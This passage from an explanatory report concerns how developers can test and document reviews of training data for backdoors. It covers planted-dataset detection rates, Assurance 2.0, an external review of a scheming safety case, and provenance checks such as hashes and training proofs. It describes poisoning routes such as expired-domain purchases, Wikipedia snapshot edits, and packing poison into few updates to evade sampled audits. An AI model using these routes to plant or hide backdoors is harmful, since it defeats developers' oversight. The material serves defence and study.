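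The share of rows flagged can also make a review look worse than it is. Suppose a filter flags 6% of the rows in a bad dataset and 5% in a harmless one. With 52,000 rows each, that is 3,120 flags against 2,600. If rows were independent and every harmless dataset had exactly the same 5% rate, the count would typically vary by only about 50, and a gap of 520 would reveal the bad dataset nearly every time. But harmless datasets differ. Draganov and colleagues set their basic word-frequency filter to flag about 5% of one ordinary dataset, and it flagged 3.6% of another clean one. On 52,000 rows, that is a difference of more than 700 flags, enough to hide the gap. So the same two row rates could mean a detection rate for whole datasets close to 100% or barely above the false-alarm rate.

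Vets have the same problem when they test some animals to decide whether a herd is infected. *Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs* separates the sensitivity of a test on one carcass from the sensitivity for a herd, which is the probability that 36 samples from an infected herd include enough positives to classify it as infected. If each sample from an infected herd has a 5% chance of testing positive, requiring one positive detects 84% of such herds, and requiring two detects 54%.

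A cut-off is necessary because false alarms add up too. In *Herd-level risk factors associated with Leptospira Hardjo seroprevalence in Beef/Suckler herds*, a study of Irish cattle, the blood test correctly cleared 86.67% of uninfected animals. With 20 animals tested, about 94% of healthy herds would have at least one false positive. The researchers instead worked out how to classify herds with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies* estimates both herd-level rates by applying a cut-off to 2,000 simulated herds of known status. A planted test estimates the same two rates for datasets.

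### Errors that exaggerate a clean review

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of repeated reviews gives too low a probability. Three rounds of the mixed review bring it down to 0.50%, whereas multiplying would give 0.526³ ≈ 0.146 and a probability of 0.15%. By the third round, hardly any visible bad datasets are left to catch, and the reviewers still flag subtle ones no more often than harmless ones. Further rounds would not bring the probability below 0.50%.

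Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they explain when a second piece of evidence is worth having. It adds most when it would be unlikely given only the first piece but likely if the claim were true. After successful tests, further successes are expected, so they recommend a different kind of evidence, such as analysing the program's code. A second reading of training data by a similar model judge is like another round of the same tests, while an experiment on the trained model is closer to what they recommend.

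The overlap between two pieces of evidence can matter more than the strength of either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider two pieces that each justify 49% confidence in a claim. Together they justify 49% if they address exactly the same doubts, 74% if they are independent, and 98% if they address entirely separate doubts.

A developer can also err by applying the detection rate for one kind of backdoor to another, often through an average. Suppose it plants ten varieties of trigger-word backdoor, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and one inductive backdoor, which they catch 5% of the time. The average over the eleven is 87%, which would bring a 1% risk down to 0.14%. But if inductive backdoors make up half the real risk, the correct figure is 0.53%. The average has to weight each kind by its share of the risk, which can't be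 inferred from the number of varieties the planting team made.

Using past discoveries as the test set creates a similar bias, because it includes only the bad datasets that the developer was able to find. Bloomfield and Rushby retell the story of American bombers in the Second World War that returned with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were fewest holes, because planes hit there had not come back and so were not counted.

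The simplest error is to treat a clean result as proof. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that for conventional systems, without other information, *n* hours of testing without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* hours without one. Showing by testing alone that a system fails at most once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can certify airliners because they also have other information.

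A clean data review would bring the probability of a backdoor to zero only if the detection rate were 100%, and no finite test can establish that. Reviewers who catch 60 out of 60 planted datasets might still miss 4.9% of such datasets. With a 1% starting probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean review could leave a risk of 0.05%. If the 60 were split evenly among four kinds and the real threat is one of those kinds, only 15 of them test for it, so the miss rate could be 18% and the remaining risk 0.19%.

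Animal-health officials also have to decide what clean samples prove, for instance before declaring a region free of a disease. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)* applies Bayes' theorem to this question for a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. The researchers limited their conclusion to the areas that had been sampled. A developer whose filters cover only part of its training data should likewise limit its conclusion to that part. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* warns against assuming that the test is perfect, that all animals are equally likely to be infected or that all are equally likely to be tested. Each of these assumptions can also be wrong for spot-checks of training data, although when risk is unequal, inspectors can concentrate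 on the riskiest sources.

A clean verdict has no weight if the review can't end any other way. If reviewers delete every row they flag and then declare the rest clean, both bad and harmless datasets will always pass, so *L* is 1. The deletions may have made the data safer, but the developer would need separate evidence for that.

### The objection that the numbers are too subjective

Most of the inputs to these calculations are judgements about how likely a hidden behaviour was before the review, which kinds of behaviour are realistic, and whether the planted datasets resemble real ones. A result such as 0.53% looks far more exact than those judgements are.

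Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, and they decided against publishing numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assesses DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. As the reviewers describe the argument, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

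The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to assess the case, each working about a day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind. They first read the case separately, then checked its logic, listed defeaters, and worked out how the model might cause harm. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

Two members of the team weighed the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. Instead of a ratio, they gave one of five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They didn't give point estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More careful arithmetic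 also wouldn't have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would hold in real use.

The reviewers graded six claims and found moderate confirmation for three and weak confirmation for the other three. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

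The review also found problems that no weighing of test results could have fixed. DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024. That was a single change that passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. Because so many defeaters remained unresolved, the reviewers didn't try to assess confidence in the case as a whole. They thought such gaps reflected the state of the field, and praised DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could examine.

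A data review would probably get similar grades. A good test with planted backdoors could strongly confirm the claim "Our reviewers found none of the backdoors they know how to recognise", but it would give much weaker support to the claim "The data gives the model no hidden behaviour".

### Confidence in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method the DeepMind reviewers used, give numbers a limited role. In the 2022 report, they argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case, and they assess it from three perspectives. The positive perspective covers how well the argument and evidence support the conclusion, and the negative one covers the doubts that people have raised and answered. The third covers residual doubts, which nobody can remove, and the developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

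They also insist that assessors check whether the argument is logically sound before calculating an overall probability for its conclusion. This order matters for inductive backdoors, which undermine the inference from clean data to a clean model. A developer who has no answer to that defeater doesn't have a sound argument, even with a calculated confidence of 99% in the conclusion.

Measuring the weight of individual pieces of evidence comes earlier, as part of the check for soundness. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about something measured, such as "the reviewers flagged nothing", from a claim about something useful, such as "the data is harmless". They then use confirmation measures to ask how much the evidence supports the useful claim. If *C* is the claim and *E* the evidence, three of these measures are

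- Keynes: log [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)]
- Eells: P(*C* | *E*) − P(*C*)
- Good: log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

Here P(*C* | *E*) is the probability of the claim given the evidence. Keynes' and Eells' measures compare the probability of the claim before and after the evidence, Keynes' as a ratio and Eells' as a difference. Good's measure compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. For a clean review, Good's measure equals log (1/*L*), so it carries the same information as the likelihood ratio.

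These measures help readers avoid mistaking a confident conclusion for strong evidence. After the weak review, a developer can truthfully say that it is 99% confident that the data is harmless, but it was also 99% confident before anyone read a row. By Eells' measure, the weak review added 0.01 percentage points and the strong one added 0.89. But Eells' measure depends on the starting probability. If the starting risk were 50%, the strong review would add about 40 points. Good's measure would be the same at either starting risk, so it is the better one to publish.

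Bloomfield and Rushby don't want assessors to apply a fixed numerical threshold. They expect assessors mostly to use the ideas informally, and to sharpen their judgement by trying different numbers. The DeepMind reviewers, who did something similar, found it valuable to examine the evidence from different angles but considered the resulting grades "not directly useful".

Estimates expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby note in their 2025 report that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

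Numbers also become less trustworthy as the calculation gets longer. The 2025 report discusses a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who got implausible results from all 12 methods they examined for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject such an argument before calculating anything. The example is still a warning for data reviews, because a list of known kinds of backdoor is also a list of hazards that may be incomplete.

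Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their own formulas. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied two earlier formulas to a seven-part fragment of a cyberattack safety case and found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in every part. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend those formulas for general use because the results are very low and hardly reflect the structure of the argument. They keep one of them, multiplication, for claims that build on one another.

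### Finding the assumption that matters most

The arithmetic is useful even when nobody trusts its inputs, because it shows which inputs the conclusion depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing, using probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air". In their model, a faulty system passes its tests 33% of the time, mainly because of the test oracle, the standard that decides whether a result counts as correct. Adding a requirement that makes a good oracle more likely lowers the figure to 13%. The exact percentages mean little, but the calculation shows how much depends on the oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct.

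The same exercise works for the five claims behind "we reviewed all the fine-tuning data, which came from trusted suppliers". The conclusion depends on all five, so multiplying the confidence in each claim gives a reasonable first approximation of the confidence in the conclusion. If a developer is 99% confident in each of the four claims about the dataset but only 50% confident that training on it has no harmful effect, the result is 48%. Complete certainty about the dataset would raise it only to 50%.

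For the mixed review, a developer can change one assumption at a time:

| Change to the mixed review | Probability after a clean review |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53% |
| Reviewers catch every visible bad dataset, not 95% | 0.50% |
| The false-alarm rate is 1%, not 5% | 0.51% |
| Reviewers catch 50% of subtle bad datasets, not 5% | 0.29% |
| A tenth of bad datasets are subtle, not half | 0.15% |
| Nine-tenths of bad datasets are subtle, not half | 0.91% |

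The result depends mainly on how many of the possible hidden behaviours come from subtle data and how often reviewers catch that data. It is also almost proportional to the starting probability. Catching visible problems more often or raising fewer false alarms hardly changes it.

A developer can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. If the safety case can tolerate a 0.2% probability of a hidden behaviour, and the other assumptions stay the same, at most about 15% of bad datasets can be subtle. The developer then has to defend a specific figure, which critics can challenge. None of the studies of filters and side effects described so far measures that share. If the developer can't defend 15%, having the same reviewers read more rows won't help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from datasets they can't tell apart from harmless ones.

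## Checking chain of custody and trusted sources

Reviewers who can't tell a bad dataset from a harmless one may still be able to establish who had the chance to alter it. A chain of custody records this, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing something odd in the text. It can support three of the claims behind "we reviewed all the fine-tuning data, which came from trusted suppliers": that the record is complete, that the data came from the stated source, and that nobody altered the data.

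### From the source to the released weights

Suppose a developer buys the New Zealand recipes from a publisher and fine-tunes a model on them. The custody record should start with the recipes' origin as well as the publisher's name, because the publisher may have commissioned them, copied them from websites or generated them with a language model. If a model wrote them, the record should include its exact version, the prompt, and any earlier models whose output it learned from.

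The publisher then calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the developer calculates the same hashes after delivery, nobody changed the files on the way.

An attacker who can replace the files may also be able to replace the list of hashes, so the publisher should sign the list. Creating a digital signature requires a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later revision sign that too.

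Between delivery and training, the developer will probably remove duplicates, filter the recipes and rewrite them as questions and answers. The developer should record each step in a tamper-evident log, where every entry contains the hash of the previous one. Suppose entry 2 records the removal of 200 duplicates and entry 3 records the rewrite. If an employee later edits entry 2, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 3. The employee could hide the edit by recalculating entry 3 and everything after it, so somebody outside the team should keep a copy of the latest hash.

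The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only database of this kind. Each lasting change to the data becomes a new entry, and whenever a training run opens the database, the developer checks its certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. Files that nobody logged won't appear in the database, so the training code should also refuse any file whose hash is missing from it.

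The last step is to bind the finished dataset to the training run and the released weights. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes doing this with a hash tree. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one root hash is left. The tree also covers details of the training procedure, such as which examples went into each step. Changing any of this changes the root, which the developer signs. The developer can also prove that one recipe belongs to a dataset of a million examples by revealing only about 20 other hashes.

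The developer should record the hash of the final weights too. Converting the weights to a different number format changes their hash, so the log has to cover any conversion before release.

### Changes made before the first hash

A hash can only show whether data has changed since the hash was calculated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that hashes and signatures verify that data matches its source, but don't detect changes made before publication. This is a serious limitation for data from the web.

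Some large public datasets are lists of links to pages and images, not copies of them. When the owner of a linked site lets its domain name expire, anybody can buy the name and put new content at the old address. According to the NSA and its partners, about $1,000 often buys control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and $60 was enough for the COYO-700M dataset. If the person who compiled the list attached a hash to each item, a developer can guard against this by discarding anything that no longer matches.

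Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. If somebody edits a page just before it is copied, the official version will include the edit and still have a correct hash. According to an estimate in the same guidance, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Data crawled from the open web may have no original version to compare with. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it.

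### Proving which data trained a model

A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. An engineer could train a model on the logged recipes and 500 unlogged documents, then sign a record that lists only the recipes. The 2020 hash-tree scheme lets a verifier catch this by repeating the training, if training is deterministic (the same inputs always give exactly the same weights) and the verifier has the resources to repeat it.

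Verifying a training run takes less computation if the verifier repeats only samples of it. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes Proof-of-Learning, a method for showing who trained a model and therefore owns it. The trainer saves the settings, the sequence of data and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints and compares the results with the saved ones. Shavit expects developers to be unwilling to reveal their data, weights or settings, so the verifier would have to work without direct access to them.

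*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers the same method for a public trust that licenses training data and wants to know that a developer used nothing else. The paper notes that if the developer had already trained the weights in the first checkpoint on private data, every later segment could still pass. Anyone who fine-tunes somebody else's model has the same problem, because even a flawless record of the fine-tuning can't show whether the original model has a backdoor. The paper also points out that checking every segment amounts to repeating the training.

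Shavit later co-wrote *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), which describes checks that require less computation. The paper introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. In one check, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Another check relies on models temporarily overfitting to data they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows no sign of this for a batch that the trainer claims to have just used, the claim is probably false.

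These checks caught every attack known at the time from research on Proof-of-Learning. But a model's overfitting to the declared data doesn't rule out training on undeclared data as well, and a backdoor would usually be planted by adding data. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that this approach couldn't reliably detect such additions.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed Proof-of-Training-Steps specifically to check for backdoors. An auditor checks the trainer's work during training. Both start from the same weights. The trainer updates the model on one batch of data, which is one step, then gives the auditor the new weights and the batch it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step with that batch, but updates only the last layer or last few layers. If the two versions of those layers differ by more than a threshold,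 the auditor rejects the step.

Checking a training step this way takes less work than repeating it. In the best case, checking a step was three times as fast as training it, so checking every step would still add about a third to the total computation. The auditor can instead check a random sample of steps, but is then less likely to see the bad ones.

The experiments used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and conventional backdoors with fixed triggers. For most of the models, checking only the last layer revealed a clear difference when 10% of a batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only at 50%. Yet 10% poisoning affected this model most, with a single step making it refuse 56% of legitimate requests containing the trigger, compared with 16% to 43% for the others. Checking a few more layers solved the problem, so an auditor shouldn't assume that checking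 only the last layer will work on a new model.

Seddik and colleagues measured how far the weights diverged but didn't report a false-alarm rate. They set the threshold from the variation between honest runs. If an auditor sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of that variation, 1% of honest steps will fail, or about 100 in a run of 10,000 steps. Someone then has to decide which failures to investigate.

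The method has several other restrictions:

- The trainer and auditor need identical hardware.
- Errors build up if the auditor checks several steps at once.
- It isn't well suited to LoRA, which leaves the last layer unchanged. LoRA is the method with which Nief and colleagues saw subliminal learning.
- The researchers tested it only on fine-tuning, not on pretraining or reinforcement learning.

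A more basic limitation is that the check only establishes whether the trainer followed the declared recipe, which is how Seddik and colleagues define success. It catches a trainer who claims to have used clean data but used poisoned data. If the trainer openly declares a harmful dataset, the auditor's weights will match and every step will pass. An inductive backdoor in the declared data would therefore pass too.

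### A record of every update

Liu and Sharma designed their system for academic research, where readers want to know whether a model trained on the test questions, but it would also work for recording chain of custody. It builds a signed hash chain with one entry for each training update. Each entry contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The system also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared data and procedure produce the recorded change.

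Training a model with about two billion parameters took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. Cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the data are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes nearly a second per update for a model with ten million parameters.

Their system has no false alarms in theory, because they prove that an honest run always passes. With checks on 1% of updates, it detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The reason is that an attacker who needs many bad updates has to get every one of them past the sampling. If the system checks each update independently with probability *p*, the chance of checking at least one of *k* bad updates is

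1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* describes a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to poison a large language model. If those documents fell into 250 different updates, checking 1% of updates would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the attacker packed them into ten updates, the chance would be 10%. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run, so their detection rates don't cover attacks packed into a few updates. Packing the poison this way might make it less effective, but a developer should test this or check more updates.

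The practical version also relies on a small, obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that a malicious trainer can't forge, copy or modify it. That may be reasonable if the trainer is a student trying to win a leaderboard, but it is a much stronger assumption if the trainer is a foreign intelligence service or an engineer who runs the computing cluster. The verifier also needs the true starting weights. Frontier models are far larger than any in the experiments, which used at most two GPUs.

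### What a trusted source can mean

A developer who calls a source "trusted" may mean that it is honest, competent or secure. A source can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

A company's good reputation doesn't guarantee that every employee is honest. Forethought lists AI company employees among the likely poisoners of training data, along with foreign powers, misaligned AI systems and combinations of these. Signatures and logs deter insiders who would have to alter data without permission, but they are much less useful against someone whose job is to add data, because that person can sign a poisoned file with a valid key and leave a perfect record. Requiring a second person to approve each addition would at least force the insider to deceive a colleague or find an accomplice.

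An honest supplier may still be insecure. If an attacker takes control of its website, servers or signing key, the developer will go on trusting the supplier's name. Data signed with a stolen key will carry a valid signature. Custody records are more useful after the breach is discovered, since they let the developer find every file that arrived while the attacker had access.

A competent source can supply accurate, well-made data without being able to predict what a model will infer from it. Knowing how to cook, for example, doesn't help a recipe publisher predict what a language model will infer from a year of menus with December missing. Anthropic's business-skills dataset was a real example of this problem. No supplier can fully guarantee against such effects, because the effects depend on the developer's model and training method as well as the data.

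When another model wrote the text, the custody record has to cover that model's history as well as the text's. The model may pass on a trait that nobody at the company running it knows about, even if the company is honest, competent and secure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises developers to prefer real data to generated data, although its stated reason is bias, not hidden traits.

Forethought worries especially about data created partway through a training run, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model might be able to tailor innocent-looking data to it. Forethought suggests adding data created during the run only if the company has tracked and vetted where it came from.

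### Forethought's three plans

Even a perfect record of the training data helps little if someone can replace the finished model. Forethought therefore describes three levels of security that an AI company might reach.

| | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model | Audits the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
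| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | No | Yes |

Forethought suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C. If so, an attacker doesn't need to poison any data, because they can fine-tune a copy of the model to serve them secretly and replace the audited one with it. Changing the prompt might be enough, so Forethought counts that as a swap too. An audit under one system prompt may reveal very little about the same weights under another, as Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving model showed.

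Plan B closes that route, but an attacker can still add data that nobody records. The company then has to find the data's effect by auditing the model, without knowing what to look for. If the behaviour appears only after a password, the auditors have to discover it without the password. Forethought expects that Plan B will ultimately not be enough to reliably prevent catastrophic poisoning, and regards it as a temporary measure for companies still working towards Plan A.

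Forethought prefers Plan A because tracking the data lets defenders filter out poisoned data before training and keep the full dataset to guide the audit afterwards. In the recipe example, auditors who have the dataset can see that December is missing and ask the model for a December menu, while auditors without it would have to think of testing December on their own.

Tracking everything requires a lot of engineering, and Forethought recommends finding out early whether defenders need it, because companies would have to start building the systems well in advance. Forethought still thinks a company will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could help with the work. That forecast is about future companies, so a safety case written today can't rely on it. A developer has to state which of the three plans describes its current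 practice.

Plan A is also an incomplete defence against inductive backdoors. The filters may pass data that looks harmless, and the auditors may not see what it implies. Forethought lists as an open research question whether harmless-looking data could give a model a password-triggered loyalty capable of sophisticated harm.

### Government guidance

Governments recommend provenance records in their guidance on AI data security, but the main documents don't make them compulsory. The NSA and its partners wrote mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They advise these organisations to consider requiring data and model suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" limits what the certificate can prove, since a supplier could honestly certify a dataset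 that nobody has yet connected with any problem.

The same agencies acknowledge that it is harder to defend against subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers but affect what a machine learns, and they call filtering the data for large general-purpose models a "best-effort endeavor". They would like developers to support claims about filtering with evidence such as test results, which planted datasets could provide.

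They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This suggestion needs more caution, because Dubiński and colleagues found that bad behaviour could disappear from ordinary tests after such dilution and return when the prompt resembled the bad data.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued its guidance with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. The guidance recommends quarantining outside data until the organisation has tested it, and keeping a register of the model versions that have passed testing. According to the guidance, tools for tracking every change to a dataset since its creation are still "in development", so reviewers should question a developer's claim to have such a history for all its web data.

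The most detailed list of records is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) minimum contents for a software bill of materials for AI, a structured inventory of what a system contains. Each model's entry includes a hash, the producer, the date of the last update and the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The inventory's author signs all of it. Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* reports that dataset entries cover provenance and the tools used to create or modify the data, so a model that rewrote the text should presumably appear there.

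The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that these elements "are not mandatory", although some countries' laws may already require a few of them. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change with the technology (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A completed inventory would make it much easier to find the source of a problem, but listing a dataset and a model together doesn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset alone. Proving that takes something like the training proofs.

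More specific rules may follow. NIST, the US standards agency, is developing sets of security controls that will cover training data and model weights, under a project now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. In January, NIST (2026) outlined plans for a separate report on controls for AI developers. Soon after the 250-document study, Sackley complained that Britain had no standard or certificate defining a trusted training dataset, and that audits examined models' outputs but neglected their training data. Without such a standard, developers decide for themselves what counts as a "trusted source" in a safety case.

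### What custody adds to a safety case

Without a good chain of custody, anybody with access to a supplier, a storage system or the training code might have made an unrecorded change to the data. Good custody narrows the suspects mainly to people who had permission to add or edit data, people who could have stolen their keys, and people who could have altered the data before it was first hashed. A developer can count the people with permission and put the number in the safety case.

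Custody also lets a developer re-examine its training data when somebody discovers a new kind of attack. Better statistical tests may appear years after a dataset passed review, but the developer can use them only if it has kept the data. Hashes alone aren't enough, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. The developer can still use them for narrower checks, such as whether a document later found to be poisoned was in the training set. Liu and Sharma built their system to answer exact queries of this sort, though a query for exact text would miss a paraphrase.

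If the deployed model's weights have the same hash as the audited weights, the audit results apply to them. The developer should also compare hashes for the system prompt and any LoRA adapters.

In the earlier illustration of an attack, the attacker had a 20% chance of getting a dataset into training, and the overall risk was about 0.1%. If custody checks cut that 20% to 2%, the overall risk would fall to about 0.01%. The risk of an accident would stay the same even if every supplier were honest and secure and every hash matched, because these checks don't lower the probability that unaltered data has a harmful effect.

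## What the review record must document

When a review finds no problems, an outsider needs a record of the review itself to judge how thoroughly the reviewers looked. The chain of custody covers only who held the data and what they changed.

Suppose a developer buys 40,000 customer-service dialogues from a contractor to fine-tune an assistant, and puts this in its safety case:

> We reviewed 40,000 dialogues from a trusted contractor, using automated filters and experienced reviewers. We found no significant problems and resolved all issues.

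This could be true if the filter was a list of swear words and two employees read 40 dialogues each, or if a team with a proven record of finding backdoors spent a month on the data. "Resolved all issues" might mean that somebody corrected three typos or deleted 9,000 dialogues. A reader can't calculate a likelihood ratio from this, so the statement should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

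### The contents of the record

An outsider needs at least eight entries:

1. Which data the review covered, in which version, and which data it left out. Text that somebody added or rewrote after the review counts as left out.
2. How the reviewers drew their samples. If they took the first 600 dialogues in the delivery, one writer may have produced them all.
3. What the reviewers knew in advance, including the exact instructions for any model judge.
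4. Which hidden behaviours the review considered, and which it knowingly ignored.
5. The detection rate and false-alarm rate from a test with planted datasets, for each kind of backdoor separately, with the number of trials.
6. What the reviewers flagged, the rule for rejecting a dataset, and what the developer did about each problem. If staff deleted the flagged rows, the record has to give the verdict before the deletion.
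7. Who carried out the review, and whether they stood to gain from a clean result.
8. Which model the developer trained on the data, and by what method, because data that leaves one model unchanged can alter another.

The developer may not know all the answers when someone else made the data. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) presents a questionnaire on machine-translation data for experts who had not created the datasets. It omits every question about preprocessing because these experts would most likely not know the answers. A developer that buys data should therefore write the questions into the contract, so that the contractor answers them while producing the dialogues.

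Where nobody knows the answer, the record should list it as "unknown", so that readers at least know where to be cautious. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, warns that people who lack the information may produce incomplete or even false documentation.

The entry on reviewers should also explain how they settled disagreements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, cites a study in which three specialists labelled eye scans. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists resolved their differences by adjudication instead of majority vote. Majority voting is particularly risky in a search for hidden behaviours, because a reviewer who is alone in noticing something odd will be outvoted.

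### Judging the quality of the evidence

All eight entries can be complete and still describe a poor review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria for judging evidence, including independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. It analyses 112 studies and reports that many safety cases in them didn't specify several of these qualities. The criteria are general, so a developer has to work out what each one means for a data review.

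A reviewer can lack independence because of incentives or because of shared errors. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to pass the data. A model judge from the same family as the model that wrote the dialogues may share its blind spots. The planting team keeps its answer key from the reviewers. Similarly, under AMLAS, the people who develop the model are not given information about the verification data.

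Coverage includes the behaviours and system prompts that reviewers considered, as well as the share of rows they read. Reviewers can read every row while considering only two behaviours. Even if they consider fifty, they can miss the system prompts that engineers add later.

A review can become outdated even if the data doesn't change. The supplier of a model judge may update it, or researchers may discover a kind of backdoor that the planted test didn't include. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to name the events that require a new check. For a data review, these should include any change to the dataset, the judge, the model or the training method.

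Another team can reproduce a review only if the developer has kept the data, the judge's version and instructions, the cut-offs and the random seed used to select the sample. Even then, the verdicts may differ between runs, so the developer should report how often repeated runs agreed.

The sample has to resemble the whole dataset, and the planted datasets have to resemble the real one. A detection rate measured on short questions and answers may not hold for long dialogues, where a pattern can spread over twenty turns.

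### An adequate record for the 40,000 dialogues

Here is a record for the same purchase that an outsider could weigh. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Data covered | 38,800 dialogues, which remained after engineers removed 1,200 duplicates from the 40,000 delivered. The contractor's staff wrote 30,000 of them, and a named language model drafted 8,800. |
| Data left out | The system prompts that engineers added after the review. |
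| Samples | A model judge read every dialogue. Two people each read the same 600, half written by staff and half drafted by the model, chosen at random within each group. |
| What the reviewers knew | The judge had a list of 12 behaviours to look for. The human readers knew only the purpose of the assistant. |
| Behaviours considered | The 12 on the list, such as favouring one brand or revealing customers' details. Nobody considered behaviours that appear only in languages other than English. |
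| Measured rates | In a blind test two months earlier, the same procedure caught 20 of 20 datasets with conventional backdoors, 6 of 20 with implied content and 1 of 20 with statistical traces. It also flagged 3 of 60 clean datasets. None of the planted behaviours was on the judge's list. |
| Flags and actions | The rule, fixed in advance, rejects a dataset if the judge flags over 2% of it or both readers report the same pattern. The judge flagged 310 dialogues (0.8%) and the readers reported no pattern, so the dataset passed. Staff then checked the 310 and deleted 22 that contained real telephone numbers. |
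| Reviewers | Members of a safety team that neither buys data nor trains models. One reader worked for the contractor until last year. The judge and the drafting model come from different companies. |
| Use | Fine-tuning of a named model with LoRA at rank 16, together with 150,000 older dialogues. |

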